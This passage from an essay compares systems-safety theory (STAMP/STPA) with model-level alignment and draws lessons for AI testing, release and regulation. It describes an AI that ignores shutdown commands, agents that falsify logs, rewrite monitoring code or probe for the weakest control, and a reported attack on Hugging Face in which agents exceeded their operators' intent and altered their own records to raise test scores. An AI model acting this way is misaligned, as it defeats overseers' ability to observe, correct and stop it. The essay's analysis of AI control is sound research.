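STAMP can analyze both the model and the system, because every controller has its own goals and process model in the control structure. Dobbe's 2022 chapter applies Leveson's four conditions for control to AI. One of his cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using software that sorted people by risk. By his account, the software used illegitimate inputs, its goals included no safeguard against false accusations, and it did not represent how an accusation would affect a family. An analyst would find these faults by examining the software itself.

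He adds that people who share control with an AI need a model of how it behaves. Testers' findings about an AI model therefore enter the analysis a second time, as knowledge its supervisors need to do their job.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's goals in its analysis. In one scenario, people supervise an AI and can shut it down. The AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals. The supervisors assume that it shares their goals, so they leave it running when they should stop it. In STPA's terms, the supervisors do not give a necessary command because their process model is wrong, and it is wrong because the AI's goals are not the ones they assume.

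In *Why failure-based thinking is not enough for AI safety*, Fillingham, a co-author of that analysis, makes the corresponding point about faults in the model. He thinks studying them is important but not enough. This position is much easier to defend than Snover's and closer to Leveson's, since she still counts component failure as a cause of accidents.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues divide existing safety practice into two traditions. *Upstream* safety is the work that AI laboratories do on a general model before anyone knows its uses. *Downstream* safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit the force it applies to frail residents, while in a factory the main precaution may be a way for maintenance workers to disable it.

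| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | What is the model capable of? | What could go wrong in this use? |
| **Typical concerns** | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, evading human control | Injury, for example from a wrong dose or a collision |
| **Main methods** | Capability tests, attempts by experts to make the model misbehave | Tracing each hazard to its possible causes |
| **Main protections** | Further training, filters, monitoring | Redundancy, varied designs, very dependable critical parts |

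Car makers' standards allow a supplier to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", before anyone has chosen a vehicle for it. One of the York researchers advised on such a case, a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so Dobbe's pessimism about such models has some basis in engineering experience.

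Expected performance also differs greatly between the two traditions. Downstream engineers may allow one dangerous failure in a million operations, while in upstream tests, tricks for getting round a model's training have worked tens of per cent of the time. If a trick works one time in five, the rest of the system must stop all but one in 200,000 successful attempts to reach a failure rate of one in a million. Whether a service needs to reach that rate depends on its use.

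McDermid and colleagues want upstream results to inform downstream analysis. Laboratories know, for instance, that a model may perform worse when conditions differ from its training. A company building a self-driving car would turn this into specific questions, such as whether road signs in France and Germany differ in size or meaning. They also sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One part covers the whole system and another covers the general-purpose model, so the case can include a claim about the model without treating it as a substitute for the rest of the argument. The proposal is an outline, and they leave the method for translating upstream findings into downstream hazards to future research.

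### Models that act on their controllers

The most serious objection to treating the model as one part among many is that a capable model can change the system around it. Unlike a valve, an AI agent may write the logs its supervisors read, revise the code that monitors it, or advise the managers who set its permissions. If it takes over enough of a company's research, it also replaces the employees who might have reported a problem. Each change can make the next one harder to notice or reverse.

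Snover's comparison with hard disks fails at this point. Engineers can build a dependable store from cheap disks because the disks fail without regard to the design. Suppose ten controls protect a system, each against a different kind of harmful action, and nine of them let through one attempt in 1,000 while the tenth lets through half. If harmful actions arise at random across the ten kinds, about 5 per cent get through. An agent that looked for the weakest control would succeed half the time. Adding more strong controls would lower the 5 per cent figure but not the agent's success rate.

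The more capable a model is, therefore, the more the strength of the controls around it depends on what the model is trying to do. At some level of capability, intent alignment would matter more to safety than any of those controls, which would contradict the conclusion that the model is the wrong unit to align.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the attack on Hugging Face as the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents devising and carrying out this kind of attack. The agents went well beyond the system their operators intended, and some altered their own records, but their goal was test scores. The attack is not evidence that a model has set out to weaken the people or institutions in charge of it, or that it could do so for long.

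Defenders of STAMP can point out that people also influence their controllers. Companies lobby the legislatures that regulate them, and Boeing shaped what the FAA knew about MCAS. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive. They acknowledge that the comparison may mislead because of an AI's speed and the scale on which it could deceive people.

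Their own analysis covers only the beginning of the problem. It includes an AI that ignores a shutdown command, but only in a simple arrangement where people supervise an AI already in operation. It leaves out managers and regulators, groups of agents that collude, AI agents elsewhere that undermine control, and systems that modify themselves. They say the work does not try to solve alignment, and they treat its application to AI more capable than people as an open question.

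Barrett and colleagues consider what would follow if no control structure could hold such a system. Modelling the system would then be useful because it would show designers that they should not build it. The theory therefore does not assume the problem away, and an analyst can state precisely which condition for control would fail. If the AI can falsify the logs, for example, its supervisors can no longer observe it. The usual engineering remedy is a better constraint, but that works only if the constrained part cannot undo it. To decide whether a proposed system is controllable, the analyst also needs facts about the model itself, including how capable it is and what it tends to pursue.

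Kroll and colleagues reject this line of questioning, refusing to ask about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when the question draws attention away from how components interact in real systems. Their objection is reasonable as a point about method, since a hazard analysis needs a particular system with particular controllers, and "AI" in general provides neither. Speculation about machines in the distant future can also distract a company from its own access controls.

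Their position is weaker as a reason to leave the topic out altogether. They count people among a system's components, often as the most hazardous ones, so their theory already covers components with purposes of their own. An analyst can study a particular agent with access to a particular company's code and monitoring, and since July 2026 has not had to invent a hypothetical case to do so. Their word "especially" may leave room for such a study.

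### What follows for tests, releases and rules

| If this is right | Evaluations | Release decisions | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only systems can be safe** | Test each service in use, and treat results about the model as one input | Decide use by use | Aim rules at services and the organisations that run them |
| **Safety can be improved at either level** | Test the model for flaws that many services would share, and each service for its own hazards | Release with a description of the flaws that deployers must handle | Divide duties between developers and deployers |
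| **A capable model can act on its controllers** | Test what the model tries to do, including when it seems unobserved | Decide before the developer uses the model internally | Cover models that nobody has released yet |

Dobbe draws the strictest conclusion about release. He thinks that in many safety-critical settings, organisations should not use general-purpose AI at all and should instead build simpler models that engineers can analyse. This advice would suit a hospital choosing a program to calculate doses, but it offers little guidance to a developer whose model will be used mostly for other work.

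Narayanan and Kapoor would keep testing models but change the purpose of the tests. They think people can always misuse a model, so testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do and give defenders time to prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that built the most powerful attack it could would have to admit it was releasing a dangerous tool. For release decisions, they compare a model with what people can already do without it. In 2024 they judged that openly released models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automatic detection of software flaws.

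That judgement needs repeating whenever models improve. According to Platformer, AI safety experts took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Defences outside the models still matter, but a change in the models made the old estimate out of date, which supports O'Keefe's refusal to exclude either level.

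If a model can weaken its controllers, a test just before public release comes too late, because the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones is the kind of precaution this view recommends, but it protects the company only if testers can learn enough in that time.

Regulators disagree less than theorists do, partly because they already use both approaches. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Dobbe objects that general certificates would suit large technology companies and provide little evidence of safety in any particular setting. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly criticise laws that apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold they consider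 arbitrary. Such a threshold makes more sense for choosing which models to examine than for measuring how dangerous they are.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, made a similar argument in June 2026 when he objected to shutting down Anthropic's most capable models. He wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the model "was never the thing that needed governing" and that the switch was. One reader agreed that the process had been opaque but replied that this did not settle how dangerous the models' capabilities were.

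McDermid and colleagues propose dividing the work between regulators. A maritime agency understands ships, so it would assess an AI that plans their voyages, but it lacks the legal powers and staff to consider risks elsewhere. A national AI regulator would handle direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence elections, and failures that could affect several industries at once, such as every transport company's booking system going down. The agencies would have to share what they find. If the maritime agency discovered that a model misreads numbers in long tables, the national regulator could warn hospitals that use the same model to read patients' charts.
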